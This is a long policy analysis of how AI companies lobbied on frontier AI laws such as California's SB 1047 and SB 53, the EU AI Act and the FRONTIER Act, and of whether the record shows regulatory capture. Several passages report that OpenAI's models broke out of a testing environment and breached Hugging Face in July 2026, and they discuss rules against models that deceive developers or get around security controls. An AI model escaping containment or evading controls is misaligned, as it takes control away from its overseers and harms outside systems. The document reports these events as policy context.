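But this can't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic split over SB 1047, since the two had similar frameworks in 2024. It also doesn't easily explain what OpenAI asked for in September 2026. According to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026), its list included mandatory monitoring for misaligned models, prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, and evaluations that a model must pass before release. SB 53 doesn't require the monitoring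 or the evaluations, and it covers the notice only in part, giving a developer 15 days to report a model that deceives it in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI was asking for rules against something it had failed to prevent two months earlier, when its own models broke out of a testing environment.

### Liability and enforcement

SB 1047 and SB 53 covered nearly the same companies but differed greatly in liability, and the laboratories reacted very differently to them. This comparison is about as close to an experiment as the subject allows. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53 before it passed, and that the bill lost safety and liability provisions. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI also warned against a "liability regime" that would push small developers out of California.

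The size of the fines seems to matter less. The EU can fine a model developer up to 3% of its yearly sales, or $300 million for the invented laboratory above. That is six times the SB 1047 fine, yet most large laboratories signed the Code. The comparison is imperfect because the Act was already law by then, and refusing to sign wouldn't have exempted anyone from it. Still, a fine has a maximum and usually follows a breach of a written duty. Under SB 1047, a court could have decided after a disaster that the developer hadn't been careful enough, and nobody could have predicted the damages.

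SB 53 doesn't remove that risk entirely. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* points out that published safety policies could help judges and juries decide what counts as "reasonable care" in later lawsuits. The labs accepted this indirect exposure with little complaint, perhaps because plaintiffs would still face the usual difficulty of proving fault.

Liability doesn't explain the associations' positions well. Eight groups, including Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and the R Street Institute, asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 even after the August amendments had reduced its liability, according to R Street's *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California's AI safety bill*. Chamber of Progress then opposed SB 53, which created no liability for harm. Andreessen Horowitz kept its position but changed its argument. In 2024 it attacked the contents of SB 1047.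 In September 2025 its lawyers argued that many state AI bills risked breaching the constitutional limits on regulating interstate commerce, according to a press report reposted by aggregoctt's *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*. That objection applies to almost any state bill, however light its requirements.

### Business models

A company's products predict its position on particular clauses better than its position on whole laws. Meta, which released its models for free download, fought duties that a developer can't perform on a downloaded copy. Google and Meta, which run large platforms, objected when Canada proposed to treat the ranking of online content as high-impact. Workday, which sells hiring software and was facing a discrimination case, wanted impact assessments.

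Some statistical evidence suggests that commercial position matters. Tallberg and colleagues compared countries as well as companies and NGOs, and found that the gap between business and everyone else in the EU's 2020 consultation was wider where the commercial AI sector was stronger. This is consistent with companies asking for laxer rules when they have more to lose, although countries with strong AI sectors may also differ in other ways.

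Firms that release their models in similar ways have taken different positions on regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell access to closed models, but they disagreed about SB 1047 and the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Mistral and Meta both publish open-weight models, but Mistral signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and Meta refused.

A change in business model can also make use-based rules less attractive to a firm. In 2022 OpenAI mostly rented its models to other companies and could plausibly say that those companies were responsible for the risky uses. Since ChatGPT, it has run one of the most widely used AI products itself, so a rule on uses can now apply directly to OpenAI, and "regulate the use, not the model" is a much less attractive slogan for it. California's "Adam's Law" on chatbots, named after a teenager who died by suicide after consulting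 ChatGPT, is such a rule. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, treats OpenAI's negotiation over the law as a sign that the company had changed its approach to the states.

### A mild law to stop a stricter one

Critics often suspect that companies offer narrow rules to avoid broad ones. The strongest evidence is OpenAI's support in June 2023 for the European Parliament's separate category for foundation models, which spared OpenAI the far heavier requirements of the high-risk list. Microsoft's request four months later to regulate only the most capable models is also consistent with this suspicion.

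In the United States, the suspicion that firms accept narrow AI laws in exchange for protection from broad ones is mostly wrong. OpenAI did the reverse when it told California in 2024 to work on bias in hiring, then asked in March 2025 for state laws on frontier models to be displaced. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't affect Colorado's law either.

The evidence better supports a weaker version of this explanation, that companies accept a mild frontier law to prevent a strict one. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) describes OpenAI as lobbying a "critical mass" of states to pass safety laws "that the industry can live with" while Congress was deadlocked. OpenAI had little reason to change this plan, since none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this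 Summer*). The states were a more immediate threat. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida was trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, which makes a national audit requirement look attractive by comparison.

But OpenAI also backed a stricter law in Illinois, which adds mandatory outside audits to what California and New York require. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, told Politico that he was pleasantly surprised. If OpenAI had only wanted the lightest acceptable law, it could have stopped at endorsing California's.

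### Beliefs about catastrophe

Companies may also ask for rules on dangerous models because they think the models are dangerous. Unlike business models, this explains why Anthropic and Musk broke with the rest of the industry in 2024. That year, Anthropic told Newsom that serious misuse might be one to three years away, while OpenAI's letter to Wiener conveyed no such urgency.

It also partly fits OpenAI's timing in 2026. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July, and in August the company asked California to toughen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 9 September it called for mandatory national rules, and six days later it backed the FRONTIER Act's independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* calls this the first time OpenAI had supported a federal requirement for outside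 assessment. The breach can't be the whole reason, since the Illinois endorsement came first, but it probably made OpenAI ask for more, and sooner.

Belief in catastrophic risk doesn't easily explain why OpenAI opposed SB 1047 fifteen months after Altman told the Senate in 2023 that AI could do great harm. Either the belief had weakened or it had never been strong enough to outweigh the objections. The belief also has no bearing on rules for hiring tools, so it can't explain half the positions in the table.

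### What changed after 2022

The table has nine rows and seven possible explanations, so it is easy to find one that fits most of the rows. Changes within one company are better evidence than differences between companies, because what the company sells and who runs it stay roughly the same. OpenAI and Microsoft both moved from opposing model duties to accepting some, and in 2023 both moved when the alternative got worse. Once Parliament had proposed duties for every foundation model, a law with no section on general-purpose AI was no longer likely, and it was worth asking for a shorter list of duties or a higher threshold.

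The alternative that firms faced probably explains most of their preferences in 2023. Existing practice mattered more by 2025, when the laboratories could comply with SB 53 largely by publishing documents they already had. Liability determined how hard firms fought. Beliefs about risk seem necessary to explain only the positions of Anthropic and Musk in 2024 and of OpenAI after the summer of 2026.

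This suggests that laboratories will generally accept frontier-only rules when they already do most of what the rules require, the rules create no open-ended liability, and the likely alternative is stricter. Companies speak well of risk tiers mainly when the duties would fall on their customers or are still years away. CCIA asked the EU to concentrate on high-risk uses in 2023, when the high-risk rules had no start date, but by 2026 it was asking Connecticut's governor to veto a bill that included much lighter rules on hiring tools. Vendors like Workday are the main exception, because they could already be sued for discrimination and the tiers offered them something in return.

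## Does the record show regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture means that the industry caused the outcome and that the public lost by it. This is a stronger claim than that companies ended up with rules they could accept, which is fairly easy to show.

### What counts as capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler concluded that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). His classic case was an established firm that uses licences or price rules to keep newcomers out.

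Later writers widened the idea. Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review separates a narrow meaning, in which regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies that supervise them, from a broad one, in which special interests influence any kind of government action. Most AI lobbying has aimed at legislatures, so only the broad meaning fits it. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), define capture as an industry deliberately and repeatedly pushing regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Carpenter also wrote about "corrosive capture", in which an industry weakens rules instead of using them against competitors.

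*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) combines these ideas into two conditions for capture. A policy must go against the public interest, and it must result from industry influence through some identifiable channel. Under this definition, bad policy that industry didn't influence isn't capture, and neither is lobbying that fails or that improves a law.

A rule that matches an industry's wishes is weak evidence of regulatory capture by itself. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) repeats this point from Carpenter. For example, Google and OpenAI wanted the EU to keep general-purpose models off its high-risk list, but so many independent scholars doubted the high-risk label that lawmakers could have dropped it without any lobbying.

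### Two opposite accusations

Some critics say that large laboratories want strict rules as a moat, because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. Dickinson argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench the biggest firms, because those firms care intensely about the details while the public barely notices them. Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), a paper summarised by Longterm Wiki, warns that powerful organisations could use AI safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly. The paper doesn't measure whether this has happened.

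The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes the accusation as a case of "bootleggers and Baptists". The phrase comes from American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers liked because the legal shops were shut. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists.

Other critics accuse companies of narrowing, delaying or diluting rules to escape them. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* cites SB 1047, which much of the industry fought "with all their might" even though it covered only a very narrow class of models.

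A company could pursue regulatory capture both by supporting new rules and by loosening existing ones. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law, so that they avoid new spending while competitors have to meet the same standard. In the game that Laufer and colleagues analysed, a weak duty on the smaller firm made the product less safe and increased the model developer's profit. Loosening a rule can also favour big firms. Tech Policy Press' *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation* objects to an EU proposal to loosen rules on using sensitive data to train AI, because small firms would struggle to document "appropriate" safeguards while dominant firms could use the data at scale.

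The two accusations need different evidence.

| | Moat accusation | Weakening accusation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the company should be asking for | Strict duties with high fixed costs and no exemption for smaller firms | Fewer duties, narrower definitions, later dates or voluntary standards |
| Who should lose | Smaller or newer competitors | The people the rule was meant to protect |
| What would count against it | The rule binds the company first, or the company supports exempting its rivals | Lawmakers made the rule stricter despite the company's objections |

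The best evidence for either one would be a dated request, a later change in the text, and drafts or emails showing that lawmakers made the change because of the request. Researchers rarely have all three.

### Who gets into the room

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, has counted meetings between lobbyists and EU officials. Its campaigner Bram Vranken reported in Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* that industry accounted for 86% of senior Commission officials' AI meetings over most of 2023. For members of the European Parliament the share was 66%, up from 56% in 2019–22. Vranken's article also calls for limits on technology companies like those on tobacco companies. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues, also using the group's data, put the Commission's figure for 2023 at 77%.

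These counts are good evidence of unequal access, but they don't show what anyone said or whether it worked. "Industry" also includes companies that disagreed with each other, such as the small European firms that wanted model developers to carry more of the duties. Officials writing rules for foundation models also had to talk to the people who built them, nearly all of whom worked for companies.

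Wei and colleagues studied how industry influences AI policy. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with experts from government, universities, think tanks and campaign groups. Most of the experts were American, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The researchers showed them a list of channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

| Channel | Interviews that named it | An example the experts gave |
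| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Warning that regulation would lose America an "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories that depend on industry's computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Saying little about training data |
| Status | 7 | Dismissing outside critics as people who have never built anything |
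| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and events held jointly with news outlets |

The numbers are counts of mentions, so they don't show that agenda-setting changes more laws than dinners do. The experts' answers about outcomes are more useful. Most experts worried that capture would produce weak rules or no rules. Only three talked about companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them said that barriers to entry don't matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

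Most of the experts also didn't think the industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. In early 2024 there was hardly any such policy to capture, so their view is weak evidence about 2026. The experts named 14 goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. People who disagree that much about the public interest will also disagree about which laws go against it.

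### What companies argue

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and searched for them by hand in 100 news articles from around the time of four events: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances. The most common kinds were attempts to shape the debate, and violations or contentious interpretations of existing laws on matters such as copyright and privacy. One of the most frequent arguments was that regulation stifles innovation.

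The paper states that it does not try to measure how much capture occurs, and its method could not do so. A company's argument can count as an instance of capture even if the argument is true and no law changed. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, much of this would be attempted influence rather than capture.

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that AI companies' safety research helps them keep control of their own oversight. In their account, companies present their safety tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments to add safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of ability. But when lawmakers propose binding rules, the companies say that the science of testing is still young. Yew and Judge quote Anthropic's letter on SB 1047, which called that immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", and a similar comment from OpenAI in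 2023.

The two claims are in tension but don't contradict each other, because a test can be good enough to guide a company that can revise it next month and still be unsuitable for a statute. Anthropic also paired its plea for flexibility with a request for liability if a weak safety plan contributed to a catastrophe, and a company that only wanted to be left alone would not ask for that. Yew and Judge make a conceptual argument without measurements, and they don't argue that the safety techniques fail. The later record gives their argument mixed support. By September 2026 OpenAI was asking Congress for compulsory evaluations before release, so OpenAI, at least, no longer treated the science as a reason to wait.

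### Who supplies the evidence

Companies could also capture regulators by being their main source of technical information. Tran and colleagues tested part of this idea with written comments to US federal agencies. They collected 40 dockets, the public files on a proposed rule or request for information about AI, from ten agencies. Of the 13,698 comments in these dockets, 2,664 remained after the researchers removed short comments, duplicates from mass campaigns and unreadable files. They used a language model to extract every source that a comment cited and compared groups of commenters at equal comment length.

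A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, compared with about seven for a trade association and nine or ten for a university or campaign group. Only individuals cited fewer, at two or three. Businesses relied mostly on websites. Their trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as the companies did, which suggests that firms leave the formal arguments to the associations.

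Tran and colleagues conclude that little supports the idea that public comments alone let the industry capture regulators through information. That limited conclusion seems right, and it is awkward for companies that call for evidence-based policy. But citations are only one kind of information. A laboratory describing how its own model behaved in testing has no paper to cite, and agencies can't get that kind of information elsewhere. The study also couldn't measure whether any comment changed a rule. Companies that can get a private meeting may not put much effort into a public comment.

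### The EU's general-purpose tier

The accusation that large companies sought regulation to hold back competitors does not fit the EU's rules on general-purpose models well. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI first tried to keep such rules out of the AI Act, and the rules Microsoft later asked for would have spared smaller developers. An EU researcher told Wei and colleagues that industry had also tried to raise the compute threshold, although a company that wants to burden its rivals should want a low one.

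A better argument for the moat accusation is that a fixed threshold covers more models over time. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that as the frontier advances, such a threshold will eventually reach small firms that may be unable to comply. The EU's threshold could do this unless the Commission raises it. Ball also argues that technology firms have seldom lobbied for regulation as a moat, which fits what they did in Brussels.

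There is stronger evidence for the accusation that industry weakened the rules. The Act doesn't require outside audits of models, and Birhane and colleagues report that the Code of Practice became weaker at each stage until its human rights protections were optional. Mistral's influence is also unusually visible. The company opened a Brussels lobbying office in the summer of 2023 and put Cédric O in charge of EU relations. Vranken says he played a key role in turning the French government against rules for foundation models, and Birhane and colleagues report that he also held shares in Mistral.

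A former minister lobbying his old colleagues for a company he partly owns is close to a textbook example of the "revolving door" between government and industry. But France, Germany and Italy failed to stop the binding duties, so the record does not show regulatory capture on the main question.

On the details of the rules, the companies' best defence is that regulators needed their help. Anyone writing a rule on testing a model for knowledge of biological weapons has to know which tests work, how long they take and what a bad result looks like. When the experts were writing the Code, most of the people who knew this worked in the AI laboratories. For this reason, Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is unavoidable and useful.

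But relying on the industry for information can also lead to capture, as Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark acknowledge in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The defence would be more convincing if critics had been able to attend the developers' workshops on the Code and challenge what the companies told the drafters.

The same problem will recur in later decisions. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the duty to report incidents depends entirely on what counts as a "serious incident". A narrow definition would weaken the law even if its text stayed the same.

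### SB 53's revenue threshold

California's SB 53 reserves its fullest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. This is close to the opposite of a barrier to entry, because OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic are above the threshold and a start-up that trains a large model is below it. Anthropic praised the threshold, and OpenAI had asked California to keep the burden on small developers light.

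Trade associations whose members include some of the largest technology companies asked Wiener to stop treating smaller developers more leniently. This was the closest thing to a request for protection from smaller competitors, but Wiener kept the exemption.

The revenue threshold also gives little support to the accusation that the bill was weakened. Wiener's late increase from $100 million would help a developer with $300 million in revenue, but it did nothing for the four largest laboratories.

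The outside audits that he dropped in the same round of amendments are a better test of capture. The governor's own experts had recommended independent evaluation, which provides a standard of the public interest set by neither the companies nor their critics. The removal of the audits, together with OpenAI's apparent input into the amendments, is probably the strongest evidence that industry influence weakened regulation in California.

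This still doesn't prove capture. The governor had vetoed Wiener's SB 1047 a year earlier, so Wiener had good reason to cut anything that might keep a second bill from becoming law. If the realistic alternative was another year with no law, the cuts may have served the public. If the governor would have vetoed a stricter bill because companies had lobbied him, the industry still influenced the bill, through the governor. The bill's text isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, but correspondence between the companies, Wiener's office and the governor's office would help.

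### The 2026 pacing proposals

David Sacks's charge of "regulatory capture" against Amodei's November plan is a version of the moat accusation. Nobody has enacted the plan, so it can't yet be capture under the definition used here. Wei and colleagues warn that accusations made during an ongoing debate can be premature. They also doubt the sincerity of some companies making them, and cite Andreessen Horowitz as an example. It is still reasonable to ask whether the plan would work as a moat if Congress adopted it.

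The waiting period is the hardest part to judge. Suppose a leading laboratory produces a new generation of models every six months, a rival is one generation behind, and a 90-day wait adds three months to each cycle. If only the leader must wait, the rival catches up in 18 months, because it completes three generations while the leader completes two. If both must wait, the rival stays one generation behind, and its lag grows from six months to nine. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

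Amodei's plan would cover companies at or near the frontier, so a rival just behind Anthropic would probably wait as well, while one much further back would not. That would tend to preserve the order among the leaders, which would benefit whichever company was in front, but it would also help everyone else close the gap.

The safety conditions could do more to exclude competitors, because a strict threshold might shut out open models while Anthropic's closed models qualified. This is the best argument for Sacks's side, though exempting open models would leave the worst risks in place.

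The accusation of weakening regulation applies better to the White House Accord, which lets each company run its own controls and choose its own auditor. This is close to what Yew and Judge describe, with safety practices substituting for binding law. But several laboratory leaders had asked for more than the Accord gave them, and the administration had argued for light regulation since 2025. The government was turning down Anthropic's requests, so it is hard to say that the company had captured it. Andreessen Horowitz and other investors who preferred light rules got more of what they wanted, though the president's advisers may simply have agreed with them.

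If Congress passes something like Amodei's plan, the risk of capture will move to the evaluators. Amodei compares them with bank examiners, but Wei and colleagues note that auditors can adopt the outlook of the people they audit, as was common in finance before the 2008 crisis. Yew and Judge make a similar point about credit rating agencies, which had a strong incentive to give generous ratings because banks paid them to rate the banks' bonds.

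Hadfield and Clark argue that their licensed private regulators would be easier to supervise because officials would watch perhaps five or ten of them instead of a thousand companies, though the government would still need solid funding. The unlicensed evaluators in Anthropic's October draft would have uncomfortably resembled the rating agencies.

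## What do the positions reveal about companies' safety priorities?

A policy position is evidence of a company's priorities only if a company with different priorities would probably have taken a different position. A company may support a good law because complying costs little, even if it does not fear a catastrophe, and one that sincerely fears a catastrophe may still shape a law in its own favour.

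Endorsing a law is stronger evidence that a company puts safety first when other companies are much less likely to endorse it. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 80% of companies that put safety first would endorse a law like SB 53, and that 60% of other companies would too, because they already publish most of the documents it requires. An observer who initially gave a company a 50% chance of putting safety first should raise that estimate to only 57% if the company endorses the law. Now suppose the law would let an agency stop a company's training runs, and that 40% of the safety-first companies and 5% of the others would endorse it. An endorsement should then raise the observer's estimate from 50% to 89%.

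This suggests judging a company's safety priorities by whether it backs binding duties that would burden it, whether it takes the same positions in private and through its trade associations as in public, and whether it keeps comparable promises when no law requires it to.

### Duties that would cost something

Anthropic's support for SB 53 is weak evidence by this standard. According to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, Amodei said of the testing and disclosure the bill required, "This is something that Anthropic actually already does." Anthropic's 2024 request for liability when a weak safety plan contributes to a catastrophe and its November 2026 plan for an agency that could halt its training are better evidence. But its record is mixed. Stein-Perlman (2025) notes in *AI companies policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*, a survey of company positions,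 that Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, criticised New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic's leaked draft of October 2026 was also weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

OpenAI mostly failed this test until 2026, when it endorsed Illinois's audit requirement and then asked Congress to require evaluations before release. The change is real, but most of it came after the breach of Hugging Face.

Musk's support for SB 1047 went against his business interests more than most endorsements did, since the bill would have covered xAI's planned models. But he was speaking for himself, Pluribus News called his support tepid, and xAI has taken no public position on the main American frontier AI bills.

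Similar examples are hard to find for Google or Meta. Both said they supported reasonable regulation while fighting SB 1047, but nearly every company says that. According to Stein-Perlman, Meta called SB 53 a step in the right direction, but only after the legislature had passed it. Microsoft asked for licences in 2023, when no bill would have imposed them, and has not commented publicly on SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act.

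### What companies say elsewhere

Google and Meta often leave it to their trade associations to oppose AI bills. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card on AI companies, reports that Google took no position on SB 53 in its own name, but that TechNet, which represents it, opposed the bill. CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed the Illinois law, SB 315. Tech:NYC, which opposed the RAISE Act, represents Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, according to Stein-Perlman.

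Because the association signs the letter, the members who help pay for the opposition don't have to defend it in public. CCIA opposes so many state technology bills that its letters may mostly reflect its own habits. But different associations have opposed frontier bills on Google's behalf in three states. Google could easily have said it disagreed, and the institute's evidence sheets contain no such statement, so it is reasonable to infer that Google at least didn't mind the opposition.

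The institute's reviewers also saw a gap between the public messages of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Google's political conduct, and called the company "largely uncooperative on policy". They described a similar gap between Musk's warnings about AI and xAI's corporate behaviour.

Microsoft contradicted itself in 2023. In Washington, it publicly proposed outside testing of powerful models, and then it privately asked European governments to delete references to independent experts from the AI Act.

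OpenAI's clearest failure involves a campaign on chatbots and children. In January 2026 it agreed with Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, to back a single California measure on chatbots and minors. A group called the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition then asked child-safety organisations for support. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*, citing the San Francisco Standard, reports that some people involved didn't know OpenAI was funding it. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* reports that the company had pledged that sum to promote the measure. The omission of its name suggests that OpenAI was uncomfortable with its role.

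OpenAI's connection to Leading the Future is harder to judge, since the company's president backs the fund but the company says it doesn't finance the fund directly. The fund reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026 (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). OpenAI began calling for mandatory national rules in the same quarter, but the timing may be a coincidence.

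Anthropic's private draft was weaker than its public position a month later, so it doesn't pass cleanly either.

Stein-Perlman's impression is that companies are more hostile to regulation in private than in public. The leaks and freedom-of-information releases suggest the same, but they are a biased sample, because private letters that match a company's public statements are less likely to be leaked or reported. This evidence can show that a particular company contradicted itself, but not how often companies do so.

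### Promises without a law

Several laboratories once promised to stop developing or releasing any model that became too dangerous for their safeguards, whatever their rivals did. By June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such pledges, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic's new policy promises only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its requirements if rivals take fewer precautions. xAI has published danger thresholds but no procedure for deciding whether to release a model that crosses one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable alternative.

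Competition is a fair excuse for weakening a promise, but a company that relies on it should want a law that also binds its competitors. The tests are therefore more useful together. Anthropic weakened its pledge and then asked for a binding law, which is what a company would do if it feared both the danger and its rivals. OpenAI did much the same, but more slowly. Google also weakened its pledge. Hassabis backed Amodei's September call to slow down, but Google has not publicly supported the FRONTIER Act or any other specific American bill that would make it slow down.

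The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so it did not cover OpenAI's pause in training or Anthropic's 14-day wait later in the year. Both were voluntary and required a sacrifice, which is some evidence that the companies take safety seriously.

Anthropic also lost a Pentagon contract by keeping a promise about a different kind of harm. In early 2026 it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. But a company can't always tell whether a customer is respecting its limits. When an interviewer asked Amodei about a strike in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he didn't know how the military had used Anthropic's system. He maintained that the use didn't cross the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

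Microsoft isn't among the companies the institute grades, so it is harder to say whether it has kept its promises.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, and its index includes an indicator called "Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations". Institute staff collect each company's public statements, consultation replies, testimony and association memberships, and list the company's positions on particular laws. Independent experts then read this evidence.

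Policy engagement is one of ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain. Each expert gives a company a single letter grade for the whole domain and decides how much each indicator matters, and the institute averages the experts' grades. If an expert weighted the ten indicators equally, policy engagement would make up a tenth of one of six domains, or one-sixtieth of the overall grade. A company that went from the worst possible policy record to the best would then gain about 0.07 points on a scale that runs to 4.3.

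In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), reviewers called Anthropic relatively supportive of safety legislation compared with other American companies. They advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind to lobby less against state safety rules. The July 2026 edition added companies' positions on the Illinois law.

| Company | Information Sharing, December 2025 | Information Sharing, July 2026 | New policy evidence in July 2026 |
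| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | A- | B+ | Endorsed the Illinois law; gave $20 million to a group supporting AI safeguards |
| OpenAI | B | B- | Endorsed the Illinois law; Brockman's role in Leading the Future |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | CCIA opposed the Illinois law |
| Meta | D- | D+ | CCIA opposed the Illinois law |
| xAI | C | D | No public position |

These grades are a poor guide to policy. Google DeepMind's rose even though the only new policy evidence was its association's opposition to a safety law, and OpenAI's fell after it endorsed the same law. Meta answered the institute's survey in 2026 but not in 2025, and its grade rose. xAI did the reverse, and its grade fell. The survey may partly explain these changes, because answering it is one of the ten indicators. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised,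 so two of the ten partly measure cooperation with the institute.

The evidence sheets are more useful than the grades, but they treat trade associations inconsistently. They count CCIA's opposition to the Illinois law and the RAISE Act against Meta, but not its "oppose unless amended" position on SB 53. The reviewers' own summary also says OpenAI opposed SB 53, although the sheets record no stance for the company.

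One of the reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which sponsored SB 53. The institute says it chose experts without conflicts of interest. Not every expert graded every domain, so she may not have graded this one. Even so, a company that opposed SB 53 could fairly object to her role.

This indicator's most important limit for judging priorities is its list of laws. The list includes the EU AI Act, frontier bills and preemption, but not Colorado's law on automated decisions or California's laws on children and chatbots. A company could fight every rule on hiring tools, and its opposition would not appear in the indicator.

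### What frontier-only rules leave out

The indicator resembles the frontier laws in that respect. Amodei told KQED that SB 53 covers "a particular subset of the risks". The law's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries applies to each incident separately, so if 60 teenagers in separate households killed themselves after talking to the same chatbot, their deaths would probably not qualify as a catastrophe under the law.

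SB 53 also sets no requirements on discrimination, job losses, pay or surveillance, so a company could comply with it while selling software that employers use to monitor staff.

### Does attention to catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Deepak P, a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, argues in his critique *AI Safety* (2024) that the focus on safety can make harmful products look respectable. His main example is a rejected job applicant who may have lost the job because of her race or sex. She has to prove it, but the software gives no reasons that she could use as proof. Sharing safety tests with a government, the kind of openness that safety policies ask for, doesn't help her. He adds that predictive policing, discriminatory insurance pricing and algorithms that push down gig workers' pay could all pass as "safe AI". He also sees technology executives' enthusiasm for AI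 safety as a sign that it doesn't threaten their business.

He is right about the applicant, who would get more from Colorado's notices and explanations than from SB 53. His evidence that safety has already displaced other concerns in legislation is weaker. He compares the EU's 2021 draft, where "safety" mostly meant the safety of people, with a 2023 press release about ensuring that AI is safe. But the final Act kept the high-risk rules on hiring, credit and policing despite the change in wording.

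Later events give critics a better argument. Since 2025, the EU's rules for models and California's SB 53 have taken effect, while the EU has postponed its high-risk rules, Colorado has cut back its law, and California's AB 1018 has failed to pass. xAI, which accepted frontier rules in Europe and then sued over Colorado's law, is the clearest example of what the critics suspect.

This doesn't show that the frontier laws caused the broad ones to fail. The California Chamber of Commerce and CCIA fought both kinds, so they weren't trading one for the other. Unions and civil society groups supported SB 53 alongside AI safety organisations, which they probably wouldn't have done if they had seen it as a substitute for protecting workers.

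Catastrophic risk also needs its own law, with duties that apply to developers before release. Courts can enforce a hiring law after a complaint because they can compensate the applicant, but nobody can meaningfully compensate the victims of a pandemic.

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) studied what companies' safety work covers by searching for keywords about different harms in technical documents for seven model families, published between 2022 and 2025. Discrimination and hate speech were a main concern from the start, and attention to cyberattacks and to biological and similar weapons grew later. Addiction to chatbots and the loss of skills through relying on them were neglected. Academic research had the same gap. Of about 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, only ten dealt with threats to cognitive or mental health.

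This is some evidence against the idea that concern about catastrophe has displaced work on discrimination in companies' safety teams. But a keyword search only shows that a company discusses a problem, not that it fixes it, and testing a chatbot for hate speech is much easier than testing whether an employer using it rejects too many women. Chalkidis and Søgaard also suggest that companies prioritize harms that the law covers. If so, a state with only a frontier law would steer safety teams towards catastrophes, which is a good reason to have both kinds of law.

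### Can firms back both?

California has enacted both narrow and broad AI regulation. SB 53 was already in force when Governor Newsom signed a set of child-protection bills that included limits on chatbot sessions in September 2026 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). The new laws penalise technology companies for harm to children (Education Week, 2026, *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media*).

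OpenAI is the best example of a laboratory that has backed both narrow and broad regulation. The measure it backed with Common Sense Media would have required chatbot companies to estimate users' ages, give parents controls, stop targeting advertising at children, and prevent chatbots from simulating romance with minors or making them emotionally dependent (Common Sense Media, 2026). These would have been substantial duties for OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT.

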